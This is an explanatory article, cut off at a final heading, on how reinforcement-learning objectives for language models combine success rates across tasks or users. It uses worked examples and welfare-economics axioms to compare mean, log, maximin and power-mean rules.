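# How to combine success on many tasks or users into one training objective

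## What is being combined, and a worked example

A large language model is a program that writes text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations and sampling one. Developers first train the model to predict existing text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

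One model usually has to serve many tasks and many people, but the training algorithm can increase only one number. Whoever trains the model therefore has to choose a formula, called an aggregation rule, that combines success at coding, at translation and at helping a distressed user into a single score. The choice affects which failures training reduces. Economists and philosophers face the same problem when they compare societies by the welfare of all their members, and they disagree about how much a gain for the worst-off should count.

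### Training by reinforcement

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) describes most reinforcement learning for language models as one loop. The algorithm draws prompts (questions or instructions) from a collection, and the model writes several responses to each. A grader outside the model labels every response good or bad. The algorithm then uses the labels to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior.

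A rollout is a response sampled during training, and its label is its reward, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For mathematics or code, the grader can be a program that checks the final answer or runs a set of tests. When a program can't grade the responses, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's comparisons of responses, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and use the model's scores as rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method at textbook length.

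It helps to think of the model as a policy, a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt. The success rate p on a prompt is then the total probability of all the responses that the grader would label 1. The algorithm needs the gradient of p, which is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving how fast p would rise if that parameter moved a little. Nobody can add up the slopes over every possible response, but there is a way around this. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. Writing π(y) for the probability of response y, r(y) for its reward and ∇ for "gradient of", this gives

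∇p = average over sampled responses y of r(y) · ∇log π(y).

So the algorithm can sample some responses, compute the parameter change that would make each one more likely, multiply each change by that response's reward, and average the results. This is a policy gradient. A common refinement subtracts the prompt's average reward from each reward. If 4 of 16 responses succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and the update makes successes more likely and failures less likely. The subtraction reduces noise in the estimate without changing its expected direction. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Davis and Recht conclude that a model that never produces a correct answer cannot improve by this method.

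### From success rates to one number

A unit is whatever one computes a success rate for. It can be a single prompt, a task such as translation, a user, or a group of any of these. A group's success rate is the probability that one response to a randomly chosen prompt from the group succeeds. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) writes the standard objective as an average inside an average. The inner average is over responses to a problem and gives that problem's success rate. The outer average is over problems. Taking this mean is an aggregation rule, though few people who use it think of it as a choice.

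A more general form leaves room for other choices:

J = v₁h(p₁) + v₂h(p₂) + … + vₙh(pₙ).

Here p₁ to pₙ are the success rates of n units. The unit weights v₁ to vₙ are positive, add up to 1, and reflect each unit's importance regardless of how well the model does on it. The function h is increasing, so more success never lowers J. Setting h(p) = p gives the mean rule, and h(p) = log p gives the log rule. Davis and Recht show that several popular algorithms perform gradient ascent on a J of this form, each with its own h, even where the designers only meant to reduce noise.

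The effect of h on training follows from the chain rule of calculus:

∇J = v₁h′(p₁)∇p₁ + v₂h′(p₂)∇p₂ + … + vₙh′(pₙ)∇pₙ,

where h′ is the slope of h. Each unit pulls the parameters in the direction that would raise its own success rate, and h′(p) multiplies the pull. That multiplier is the weight function w(p), which *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to compare objectives. Under the mean rule the slope is 1 everywhere, so one extra percentage point is worth the same on a hard task as on an easy one. The logarithm has slope 1/p, which is 10 at a success rate of 0.10 and about 1.1 at 0.90. Going from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.095 to the logarithm; going from 0.90 to 0.91 adds only 0.011.

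Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, note that the correspondence between an algorithm's weights and a function h holds only for rewards of 0 and 1. Also, w(p) alone does not determine how strongly a unit affects training, because the last factor, ∇p, can be much longer for some units than for others. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, gave three sets of mathematics problems equal weight by sampling them equally often, but this did not divide the training effort equally. Squared gradient lengths for simple arithmetic were up to 33 times those for the harder sets, so the gradients themselves were up to about 5.7 times as long. Yet arithmetic improved least in the second half of training.

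Some rules are not sums of this kind. Maximin, for example, maximizes the success rate of the worst-off unit, so it gives all the weight to whichever unit currently has the lowest success rate.

### Three policies, four tasks

Suppose a developer can train any one of three policies, with these hypothetical success rates:

| Policy | Coding | Mathematics | Translation | Crisis support | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
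|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.66 | **0.64** | 0.40 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.49 | **0.45** |

With equal unit weights, the means are

- A: (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.10) / 4 = 2.80 / 4 = 0.70
- B: (0.80 + 0.75 + 0.70 + 0.40) / 4 = 2.65 / 4 = 0.66
- C: (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.45) / 4 = 1.95 / 4 = 0.49

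The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four rates. Its logarithm is the average of the rates' logarithms, so the two measures rank policies in the same order.

- A: 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.0727, with fourth root 0.52
- B: 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.168, with fourth root 0.64
- C: 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.0563, with fourth root 0.49

The minimum needs no arithmetic: 0.10, 0.40 and 0.45. So the mean rule selects A, the log rule B and maximin C.

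The rules disagree about moving from A to B, which lowers success by 0.15 on each of three tasks, 0.45 in all, and raises it by 0.30 on crisis support. The mean rule counts this as a loss because the total falls. The log rule favors it because success on crisis support quadruples while each of the other tasks loses less than a fifth, so the product more than doubles. Moving from B to C lowers success by between 0.20 and 0.30 on each of three tasks and raises it by 0.05 on the fourth. With equal unit weights, this is worse under both the mean and log rules. Maximin favors it because losses on the other three tasks don't matter as long as crisis support remains the lowest. None of this makes one policy correct, since A fails nine in ten people who come to it in a crisis and C fails at least half of all users.

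The crisis task has a real counterpart in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes training the model to recognize distress, calm the conversation and guide people toward professional help. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the share of responses to suicide-related prompts that followed the company's rules rose from 77 to 91 percent. That is far above any of the three policies here, so the example exaggerates the gap between tasks. But it is realistic about how small the task can look next to the others. KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm* reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15 percent of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

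Unit weights can change the outcome as much as h can. Suppose crisis support has weight v and the other tasks share the rest equally. A's mean is then 0.90(1 − v) + 0.10v and B's is 0.75(1 − v) + 0.40v, so B's is higher when v exceeds one third. If v were instead 0.0015, using the user share as a rough proxy for traffic, A's mean would be about 0.90, and failing at crisis support every time would lower it by 0.00015.

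### When the choice of rule matters

We can now add a policy D with success rates of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50. It equals A on three tasks and beats all the other policies on crisis support. Its mean is 0.80, its geometric mean 0.78 and its minimum 0.50, so it comes first under every rule.

Davis and Recht point out that if the policy is flexible enough to answer every question correctly, and training finds the best policy, then every increasing h gives the same result. The policy puts all probability on correct answers, so p = 1 for every question, which also maximizes the minimum success rate. The choice of h also makes no difference when there is only one question, because any increasing function of a single success rate ranks policies in the same order. They see no reason to prefer any h to the plain mean, and compare the dispute to the one over which of two standard loss functions is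 better for training a classifier. But they grant that the practical effect of h is hard to predict when there are several questions, which is the usual case.

The rule therefore matters only when something is scarce. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) works out exactly when scarcity forces tradeoffs between prompts in a simple model. A policy is a mixture of problem-solving strategies, and all prompts share the same mixture, so giving more probability to one strategy takes it from another. If each strategy can solve some prompts that no other strategy can, any change that raises average success lowers success on some prompts. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every prompt, moving probability to it lowers success on none. In general, gains on some prompts require losses on others exactly when one can assign every prompt a positive weight so that all strategies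 have the same total weighted success.

Even when each strategy in a mix is the best at some prompt, another mix can do better on some prompts and worse on none. Liu gives an example with three prompts, X, Y and Z. One specialist strategy always solves X, another always solves Y, and each solves the other's prompt 90% of the time and Z half the time. A generalist solves X and Y 96% of the time each and Z always. Moving 6 percentage points of probability from the X specialist and 4 from the Y specialist to the generalist leaves success on X unchanged and raises success on Y by 0.2 points and on Z by 5.

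The result depends entirely on the prompts sharing one mixture. Liu also proves that if every prompt had its own policy, exact gradient training would never lower any success rate. A real language model lies somewhere between these two cases, since it can adapt its approach to each prompt but uses the same parameters for all of them.

Studies disagree about how much real tasks compete. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, general chat and instruction following. Mixed training fell short of the best single-domain models. Even a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 90% mathematics and 10% chat did worse at mathematics than one trained on mathematics alone. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), however, reports little interference among mathematics, coding, science,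 instruction following and tool use in a 4-billion-parameter model. The jointly trained model scored 81.2 on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), against 77.7 for the mathematics specialist, although it scored about two points below the coding specialist on coding. One plausible reason for the difference is that Cai and colleagues included chat, which they graded with a reward model and which may favor a different style of response than mathematics does.

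Some of the competition comes from the training procedure rather than the model's limits. Cai and colleagues removed the conflicting parts of the domains' gradients, module by module, and gained 4.5 points on average over ordinary mixing in one of their model families. That gain resembles the step from A to D more than the one from A to B. The problem persists in larger models, though. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) improved on that method by a further 5.7% on a 30-billion-parameter model, and found that an update for one domain can substantially damage another even when their gradients point in broadly the same direction.

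Training time is also limited, so the choice of rule can matter even if every rule has the same optimum. Heckel and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on number puzzles, starting from a success rate of about 0.025. Every weighting they tried raised it to about 0.74. The weightings that most favored low-success prompts then reached about 0.80 while the others stalled, so emphasizing hard prompts raised the plain average too. In two further experiments, with starting success rates of 0.3 and 0.4, the choice of weighting made no notable difference. A developer whose model already does fairly well on every unit may therefore gain little from a different rule. Where some task lags, reweighting can help it without lowering the average much. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) reweighted tasks during training and improved the worst task's performance while average accuracy stayed competitive.

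A penalty on drift from the starting model has a related effect. Lambert describes this penalty, which RLHF usually includes but developers often drop when they train for reasoning. With the penalty, raising a unit's success rate improves the objective only until the next gain is smaller than the penalty for the extra drift it requires. The slope of h helps determine where that point is.

Conflicting wishes are the only source of scarcity that better training cannot remove. If two users want incompatible answers to the same prompt, and the model's input doesn't identify which of them is asking, their success rates add up to at most 1.

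## Choosing the units and checking that their scores can be compared

In the four-task example, the tasks were already defined. Before choosing an aggregation rule, a developer has to decide what counts as one unit. Two developers with the same policies and prompts can group the prompts into units differently and so choose different policies.

### Splitting and merging units

Suppose the developer replaces coding with five tasks, one per programming language, and each policy does equally well in all five. With equal weights on the eight units, the means become

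- A: (5 × 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.10) / 8 = 6.60 / 8 = 0.825
- B: (5 × 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.70 + 0.40) / 8 = 5.85 / 8 = 0.731
- C: (5 × 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.45) / 8 = 3.95 / 8 = 0.494

The policies are the same as before, but A's lead over B has grown from 0.04 to 0.094 because coding now has five eighths of the weight and crisis support only one eighth. The minimums are still 0.10, 0.40 and 0.45. B still scores higher under the log rule, with a geometric mean of 0.72 against A's 0.70, but adding a sixth programming language would put A ahead.

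The developer can undo the change by dividing coding's original weight of 0.25 among the five languages, which returns A's mean to 0.70. *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) makes this an axiom called weighted decomposability, which requires the aggregate to stay the same when a unit is split into parts that each have its score and together have its weight. Giving every dataset equal weight violates this axiom whenever someone splits a dataset in two.

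Suppose the developer instead groups crisis support with general conversation, where it makes up 2% of prompts, and that A, B and C succeed at rates of 0.90, 0.75 and 0.50 in other conversations. A's success rate on the merged group is 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.884. Its mean over the four units is now 0.90, and its minimum is its translation score, 0.85. A comes first under the mean, log and maximin rules, although its crisis responses are no better than before. Getting every crisis response right would raise its mean by less than 0.005 and would not change its minimum.

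Crisis support now barely affects the mean because merging cut its weight from 0.25 to 0.005. Its score also no longer counts separately toward the minimum, which uses the merged group's average success rate. Whatever rule a developer uses to combine units, success within each unit is averaged. Splitting a unit can therefore lower the minimum but never raise it. For example, if coding included a rare language in which A succeeds 5% of the time, making that language a separate unit would lower A's minimum to 0.05.

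Merging people can hide a compromise. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example in which half the users value three answers at 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the developer pools everyone's comparisons, any two answers win equally often, so a reward model fitted to the pool can't identify the middle one as the compromise. If the developer keeps the two groups apart, maximin and the log rule both select it. (The mean rule is still indifferent, since every answer averages 0.5.)

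When units are very small, their success rates are hard to measure. If 100 units all have a true success rate of 0.5 and a developer samples ten responses from each, then about two times in three, at least one unit will show a success rate of 0.1 or lower. A developer using maximin would then work on a problem that doesn't exist. A reasonable compromise is to make a task its own unit when failure on it would matter even if everything else went well, and to collect enough prompts to measure its success rate.

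### What each rule needs to compare

Scores for different units often come from different graders, and a point from one grader may not be worth the same as a point from another. Economists have the same problem when comparing people's welfare. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) observed that earlier work had considered only two extremes, full comparability of welfare between people and none at all, and set out to study comparability systematically.

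The main tool is an invariance requirement. It rules out any aggregation rule whose ranking could change when the scores are altered in a way that leaves the usable information intact, such as switching from fractions to percentages. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, points out that many principles of social judgment similarly limit which information may count.

The three policies show how the rules differ. This table gives the policy that each rule selects after a change to the original scores.

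| Change to the scores | Mean rule | Log rule | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Double the crisis-support score | B | B | B |
| Add 0.5 to the crisis-support score | A | A | B |
| Add 1 to every score | A | A | C |
| Take the square root of every score | B | B | C |

If a developer sets the reward for success in crisis support to 2 instead of 1, every policy's score on that task doubles. B's advantage over A on the task then counts as 0.60 instead of 0.30, which exceeds its combined loss of 0.45 on the other tasks, so the mean rule switches from A to B. Any factor between 1.5 and 15 has this effect, and above 15 the mean rule selects C. The log rule's choice does not change, because doubling the scores on one task doubles the product of scores for every policy.

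Adding 0.5 to the crisis-support score raises every policy's total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the mean rule's choice. It does affect the product, because A's crisis score rises from a quarter of B's (0.10 against 0.40) to two thirds of it (0.60 against 0.90). Even adding 1 to every score changes the log rule's choice. Taking the square root of every score preserves their order, so the worst-off unit stays the worst off, but it shrinks the gaps between high scores more than those between low ones, and the mean rule depends on the gaps.

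The mean rule therefore requires gains to be measured in the same unit, but the scores don't need a common zero. Maximin requires score levels to be comparable. Rescaling each task's or user's scores separately doesn't change how the log rule ranks the options, but the rule does require a meaningful zero.

### Why the rules have these requirements

Under fairly weak conditions, the available comparisons also determine the rule. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, assume that the ranking of two options depends only on their own scores, that an option better for someone and worse for nobody ranks higher, and that it doesn't matter which person has which score. If the ranking must also stay the same when each person's zero is shifted separately, with everyone's gains measured in the same unit, the only possible rule is the sum.

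The proof starts with two lists of scores that have the same total, (1, 5) and (2, 4). Shifting the first person's zero by 1 and the second person's by 4 turns the lists into (0, 1) and (1, 0). These differ only in who gets which score, so they rank equally, and the original lists must too. Longer lists take more rounds of sorting and subtracting, but any two lists with the same total end up as all zeros.

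Suppose instead that only levels are comparable, and that people who are indifferent between two options have no influence on how those options are ranked. When two people prefer different options and one of them is worse off under both, the ranking must either always favor the worse-off person or always favor the better-off one. Excluding the second possibility leaves leximin, which is maximin with ties broken by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. The sizes of gains and losses can't be compared when only levels are comparable, so no loss to the better-off person can outweigh a gain to the worse-off one. This is why maximin preferred C to B for a gain of 0.05 on crisis support.

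*Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) shows that when scores are always positive, a continuous ranking that stays the same when each person's scores are rescaled separately must use a product, possibly with a different exponent for each person. Taking logarithms turns each rescaling into a shift, so the argument for the sum applies. d'Aspremont and Gevers note that even this rule keeps one comparison between people, because each person's zero has to stay fixed, for instance at that person's worst outcome. In Nash's theory of bargaining, the zero is what each side gets if they fail to agree.

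If scores can't be compared between people at all, so that anyone may shift and rescale each person's score separately, the same kind of conditions lead to dictatorship, meaning that one person's strict preference always prevails. If we also require equal treatment, every list of scores ranks equally. Any usable objective will therefore compare a point in coding with a point in translation somehow, so a developer who refuses to say how they compare is not being neutral.

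Economists dispute whether maximin requires less information than the sum. *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* argues that, under very general conditions, anyone able to compare levels can also compare gains. The 1977 article by d'Aspremont and Gevers similarly concludes that any saving in information is illusory once one allows comparisons between people. This seems right for a developer, since someone who can say that 0.45 on crisis support is worse than 0.50 on coding can usually also say something about how much an improvement on each would be worth.

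Several people may also make these comparisons and disagree. Roberts (1996), in *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility*, studies how to merge conflicting judgments about how people's utilities compare. If ratios in the judgments are meaningful, mild conditions lead to a weighted product. If only levels and differences are meaningful, the merged judgment must follow a single judge.

Invariance requirements are limited because numerical utilities alone don't show whether well-being has changed or only the unit of measurement has. The philosopher Jacob Nebel addresses this by replacing the numbers with the levels of well-being they represent. Training scores have the same problem. If the average score on a task doubles, the model may have improved or someone may have rewritten the grader, and only an improvement in the model should count as progress.

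### Axioms and the power mean

The mean, the geometric mean and the minimum belong to one family. The power mean of success rates p₁ to pₙ with unit weights v₁ to vₙ is

M = (v₁p₁^q + v₂p₂^q + … + vₙpₙ^q)^(1/q).

When q = 1, M is the mean. As q approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean. As q falls toward minus infinity, M approaches the minimum. Maximizing M is equivalent to maximizing the general objective J with h(p) = p^q/q, so the weight function is p^(q − 1). At q = −1, a unit with a success rate of 0.10 gets 81 times as much weight as one at 0.90, compared with 9 times as much under the log rule. In the worked example with equal weights, A has the highest power mean when q is above about 0.68, C when q is below about −7.2, and B when q is between those values.

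Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, derives this family from axioms that economists use for welfare, and the 2023 paper weakens some of them. Each axiom excludes some rule that a developer might otherwise consider:

- Monotonicity: when all scores are positive, raising any unit's score raises the aggregate. This excludes the median. Strictly, it also excludes the minimum, which belongs to the family only as a limit.
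- Symmetry: swapping two units' scores along with their weights changes nothing. This excludes giving one named task, such as coding, special treatment beyond its weight.
- Continuity: a tiny change in scores never causes a jump. This excludes leximin, where a tiny difference in the lowest score overrides everything else.
- Separability: units on which two policies tie don't affect which policy ranks higher. This excludes averaging the two lowest of three scores. Compare (0.2, 0.8) with (0.4, 0.5) when a third unit scores the same under both policies. If the third score is 0.9, the first policy wins by 0.50 to 0.45. If it is 0.1, the second wins by 0.25 to 0.15.
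- Scale invariance: multiplying all scores by the same number doesn't change the ranking. This excludes h(p) = log(1 + p), which some might use to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. It ranks A first if one writes the scores as fractions and B first if one writes them as percentages.
- Preference for equalizing transfers: moving some success from a better-off unit to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, never lowers the aggregate. This excludes values of q above 1. With q = 2, for example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a power mean of 0.64, so they rank above two scores of 0.5.

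Together with weighted decomposability, the first four axioms imply that the aggregate M is an increasing function of a weighted sum of h(p). Scale invariance restricts h to powers and the logarithm, and the transfer axiom limits the exponent q to 1 or less. Also requiring M to double when every score doubles, and to equal 1 when every score is 1, fixes its scale.

Separability is probably the easiest of these to give up. A developer may have good reasons to care about the worst tenth of outcomes as a group, and would then want a rule outside the family.

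The axioms don't determine q. Cousins considers stricter versions that would narrow the choice, but they can't all hold together. If an improvement to one unit must always count, even while another unit is at zero, then q must be above 0, which excludes the log rule. If reducing any unit's score to zero must reduce the aggregate to zero, then q must be 0 or below. If some transfer from the best-off unit to the worst-off must be a strict improvement, then the plain mean is excluded.

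The result also depends on whether one aggregates successes or failures. Cousins shows that the two are not equivalent, except for the mean and for rules that depend only on the worst-off unit. Consider one policy with success rates of 0.95 and 0.05 and another with 0.25 on both units. The geometric mean of success favors the second policy, by 0.25 to 0.22. Minimizing the power mean of the failure rates with q = 2 also favors equality, because it penalizes large failures disproportionately, but it favors the first policy, which scores 0.67 against 0.75 for the second. Zero success is a special point for the log rule, as zero failure is for a ratio of failure rates.

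Rules near the log rule are also the hardest to estimate, because the slope of the geometric mean becomes infinite as any score approaches zero. A unit with a true success rate of 0.001 has a 90% chance of producing no successes in 100 samples, which would make the estimated geometric mean of all units zero. Cousins proves bounds on the number of samples needed, and these bounds can grow exponentially when q is near 0 or when some unit's weight is near zero. A small weight causes trouble because a score of zero still makes the geometric mean zero, and the smaller the weight, the more abruptly the mean falls as the score approaches zero.

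### Pass rates share a scale but not an importance

Success rates satisfy most of these requirements. Zero means that the model never succeeds, one means that it always does, and a gain of 0.1 means one more success in every ten attempts, whatever the task. But random guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions scores 0.25 on average, so (p − 0.25)/0.75 is a better measure where the zero point matters. Graders also vary in strictness. If the coding grader accepts any program that passes two tests and the crisis-support grader requires a response to meet ten criteria, a lower score on crisis support may not mean worse service.

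Successes measured on a shared scale can still differ in value. One more good response to a person in danger is worth more than one more good translation of a menu, but the two success rates don't reflect this. Unit weights should account for the difference, separately from the priority that q gives to units with low scores.

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates these two things when deciding whose opinions to collect. An AI model predicts which responses each person would prefer, and a limited budget pays for some of their real answers. Each person's score is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels used for that person, so all scores are on the same scale. The value of an extra answer is roughly the expected reduction in error, times a fixed weight for the person's importance to the application, times (score + 0.5)^(q − 1). The main experiments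 compare equal weights with q = 1 to double weight for a designated group with q = −5.

The added 0.5 keeps the formula away from zero, but it also weakens the priority for low scores, as adding 1 to every score did in the table. Ding and colleagues also prove that if exactly one allocation is best for the worst-off person, the weighted and unweighted objectives both select it when q is sufficiently negative. Unit weights therefore lose their influence as the rule approaches maximin. A developer who wants maximin to reflect importance has to set different targets for different units, for example by comparing each unit's success rate with the minimum acceptable for that unit.

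### Reward-model scores have an arbitrary zero

Reward model scores are harder to compare across prompts, because developers usually fit the models to comparisons between responses to the same prompt. In the standard model, the probability that people prefer a response with score s to one with score t is 1/(1 + e^(t − s)), which depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons can't determine the zero point, which can differ for every prompt.

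They do determine a unit, since a difference of 1 always corresponds to a 73% chance of preference. But this unit measures how consistently people agree, which is a poor guide to how much is at stake. Nearly everyone may prefer the response without spelling mistakes, while people disagree about which of two pieces of medical advice is better.

If the zero point of each prompt's scores is arbitrary, the mean rule still ranks policies correctly as long as the mix of prompts stays fixed, because the offsets add the same amount to every policy's average. But arbitrary zero points make maximin meaningless and can leave the log rule undefined. Suppose responses to one prompt can score between −3 and −1, and responses to another between 2 and 6. A policy gives the best response to the first prompt and the worst to the second, so it scores −1 and 2. Maximin then directs all effort to the first prompt,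 even though only the second can be improved.

One fix is to subtract a baseline, which is the score of a reference response to the same prompt, perhaps from the model before training. If the reference responses score −1.5 and 5, the policy's relative scores are +0.5 and −3, and the second prompt correctly appears as the worse one. The formula above converts these differences into probabilities of beating the reference, 0.62 and 0.05. These probabilities have a meaningful zero, so even the log rule can use them. However, the result depends on the quality of the reference. If the original model already gave the worst response to the second prompt and the policy still gives it, the policy's relative score there is 0, which looks acceptable.

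The baseline has to stay fixed. If it is the current policy's own average reward on each prompt, as in policy gradient training, every prompt's average score becomes zero after the subtraction, so the results can't show which prompt the policy handles worst.

Normalization also adjusts the unit. A developer can divide the scores on each prompt by their standard deviation, or rescale them so that the worst response in some pool gets 0 and the best gets 1. This helps when graders use unrelated scales, but it treats the full range of scores on every prompt as equally important. A small difference between nearly equal responses to one prompt can then count as much as the difference between a helpful and a harmful response to another.

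Rescaling by the range also makes the outcome depend on responses that neither policy would give. If the responses in one prompt's pool score from 0 to 4 and two policies score 3 and 1, the first policy leads by 0.50 after rescaling. If it trails by 0.40 on another prompt, it wins overall. Adding a response that scores −4 to the first prompt's pool doubles the range and shrinks the lead to 0.25, so the second policy now wins overall, although neither policy has changed. In their 2002 survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers observe that one can construct comparisons between people by letting such irrelevant options count, but they doubt that the resulting rankings are suitable for judging welfare.

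Regret measures the distance from the best achievable score. For the two prompts above, regret is 0 on the first and 4 on the second, which shows where improvement is possible more accurately than the earlier measures do. Regret cancels each score's arbitrary zero but not differences in unit. It is also useful for success rates, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose specialist models, each trained on one of the four original tasks, reach 0.95 on coding, 0.90 on mathematics, 0.85 on translation and 0.50 on crisis support. Policy A's largest regret is then 0.40, on crisis support. B's is 0.15, and C's is 0.45, on coding. Minimizing the largest regret selects B, whereas maximin selected C, which gives up nearly half of the achievable success on coding to get close to the limit on crisis support.

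The best achievable score is hard to estimate. Training a specialist for every unit takes a lot of compute. Taking the highest score among many sampled responses takes less, but that score is often a reward model error. For safety, underestimates are worse than overestimates. If the best specialist succeeded at crisis support only 10% of the time, policy A would have no regret on that task, even if a higher success rate were achievable.

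## Averaging success

### The case for the mean

If each unit's weight equals its share of requests, the mean rule maximizes the probability that the model succeeds on a randomly chosen request. With equal traffic on the four tasks, policy A succeeds most often, on 70% of requests. Someone who didn't know which task they would need and minded every failure equally would choose A.

This reasoning works when the rewards already measure what matters and losses add up. If each failure wastes ten minutes of someone's time, the total time lost depends only on the number of failures. If some failures are more harmful than others, the developer can adjust the rewards or the unit weights and still use the mean. But some losses don't add up. If a job needs all four skills and failures are independent, its success rate is the product of the four rates, which is 0.07 for A and 0.17 for B. Ten failures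 for one person may also be worse than one failure each for ten people.

The mean is also easy to train on, because a single response to a single prompt gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient. The gradient for any other h depends on the slope h′(p), and p is unknown. Davis and Recht consider algorithms that sample M responses per prompt and weight each one according to its own reward and how many of the others succeeded. The expected update then follows an objective whose slope is a polynomial in p of degree at most M − 1. With one response the slope is constant, so the mean is the only option. The log rule's slope, 1/p, isn't a polynomial, so no fixed number of responses reproduces it exactly.

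### Offsetting, rare units and easy progress

Under the mean rule, a gain on one unit cancels an equal loss on another, however badly the second unit is already doing. A's success rate on crisis support could fall from 0.10 to zero without lowering the mean if its success rate rose to 1.00 on coding and 0.96 on mathematics.

An average can also hide large changes in individual scores during training. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, one after another. The mathematics score fell from 66.5 after its own stage to 57.7 at the end. Over the same period, the average of the four scores fell only from 64.8 to 64.3, because writing gained 5.1 points and question answering gained 1.8. Each stage trained on a single domain, so the run didn't maximize the average, but a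 developer who watched only the average would have missed the drop in mathematics. The drop was also avoidable, since a short extra round of mathematics training brought the score back to 66.0, while lowering writing by 0.6 points and slightly raising the other two scores.

Rare units have little influence when the weights follow traffic. In the crisis-support example, where crises made up 0.15% of traffic, a crisis failure would have to count about 330 times as much as any other failure for B to score higher than A under the mean rule. A developer can set such a weight, but only after noticing the problem and choosing a number. People with unusual preferences similarly have little influence when a developer fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons.

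Maximizing the mean also favors the tasks that improve fastest. Training follows the direction in which the average rises most steeply, so if coding improves ten times as easily as crisis support, it improves first, and the training budget may run out before crisis support catches up. *Multi-Task GRPO* reports this pattern for an arithmetic puzzle trained alongside two harder reasoning tasks.

Training effort can even go to a task on which the model has almost nothing left to learn. Wu and colleagues found that simple arithmetic produced much longer gradients than two harder sets of mathematics problems. They also tried sampling tasks with longer gradients more often, which exaggerates the imbalance. With this sampling, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 99.6% instead of 99.2% on arithmetic, but 64.2% instead of 68.4% on one harder set and 34.2% instead of 41.4% on the other. Across three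 models and two collections of tasks, the sampling lowered the average score in five of six comparisons. A long gradient is therefore a poor reason to train more on a task, even for a developer who cares only about the average.

### Task interference

Task interference occurs when an update that helps one task lowers success on another. Write g₁ and g₂ for the gradients of two tasks' success rates, and suppose the training step is a small number η times v₁g₁ + v₂g₂. The second task's success rate then changes by about

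η(v₁ g₁·g₂ + v₂ g₂·g₂).

The dot product g₁·g₂ is positive when the gradients point in broadly similar directions and negative when they point in broadly opposite ones. The term g₂·g₂ is the squared length of g₂, so it is never negative. Success on the second task therefore falls when g₁·g₂ is negative and larger in magnitude than g₂·g₂.

For example, suppose a model has only two parameters and the gradient is (3, 0) for coding and (−1, 1) for crisis support. With equal weights, the step is η times (1, 0.5). Coding success rises by 3η and crisis-support success falls by 0.5η. The mean rises by 1.25η, so the step counts as an improvement under the mean rule.

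The formula covers one small step. Over many steps, tasks can damage each other even when the dot product is close to zero, as it was for mathematics and question answering when Ding, Xiong and Yang trained on all four domains together. They found that training on different domains mostly changed different neurons, but that mathematics and question answering used many of the same neurons when the model ran. Question-answering training could therefore disturb mathematics without changing the neurons that mathematics training had changed most. To test this, they undid the question-answering update in about a tenth of the network, where they expected conflict. This recovered 57% of the accuracy that mathematics had lost during that stage and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points.

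Training on one task can also interfere with another by changing how varied a model's responses are. Cai and colleagues found that mathematics training usually narrows the range of a model's responses, while chat training widens it. A model trained on mathematics and then chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a model trained only on chat. A model trained in the reverse order scored only 1.3 points lower on mathematics than a mathematics-only model, but the mathematics training erased much of what it had learned about chat.

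Dot products can also be positive, in which case the tasks help each other. *To Mix or To Merge* compared joint training on five domains with training five specialists and merging them, and found little interference among the domains. Joint training did about as well as merging with 58% of the computing time. With similar budgets, joint training scored 4.15 points higher on average over nine benchmarks.

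### What unit weights can repair

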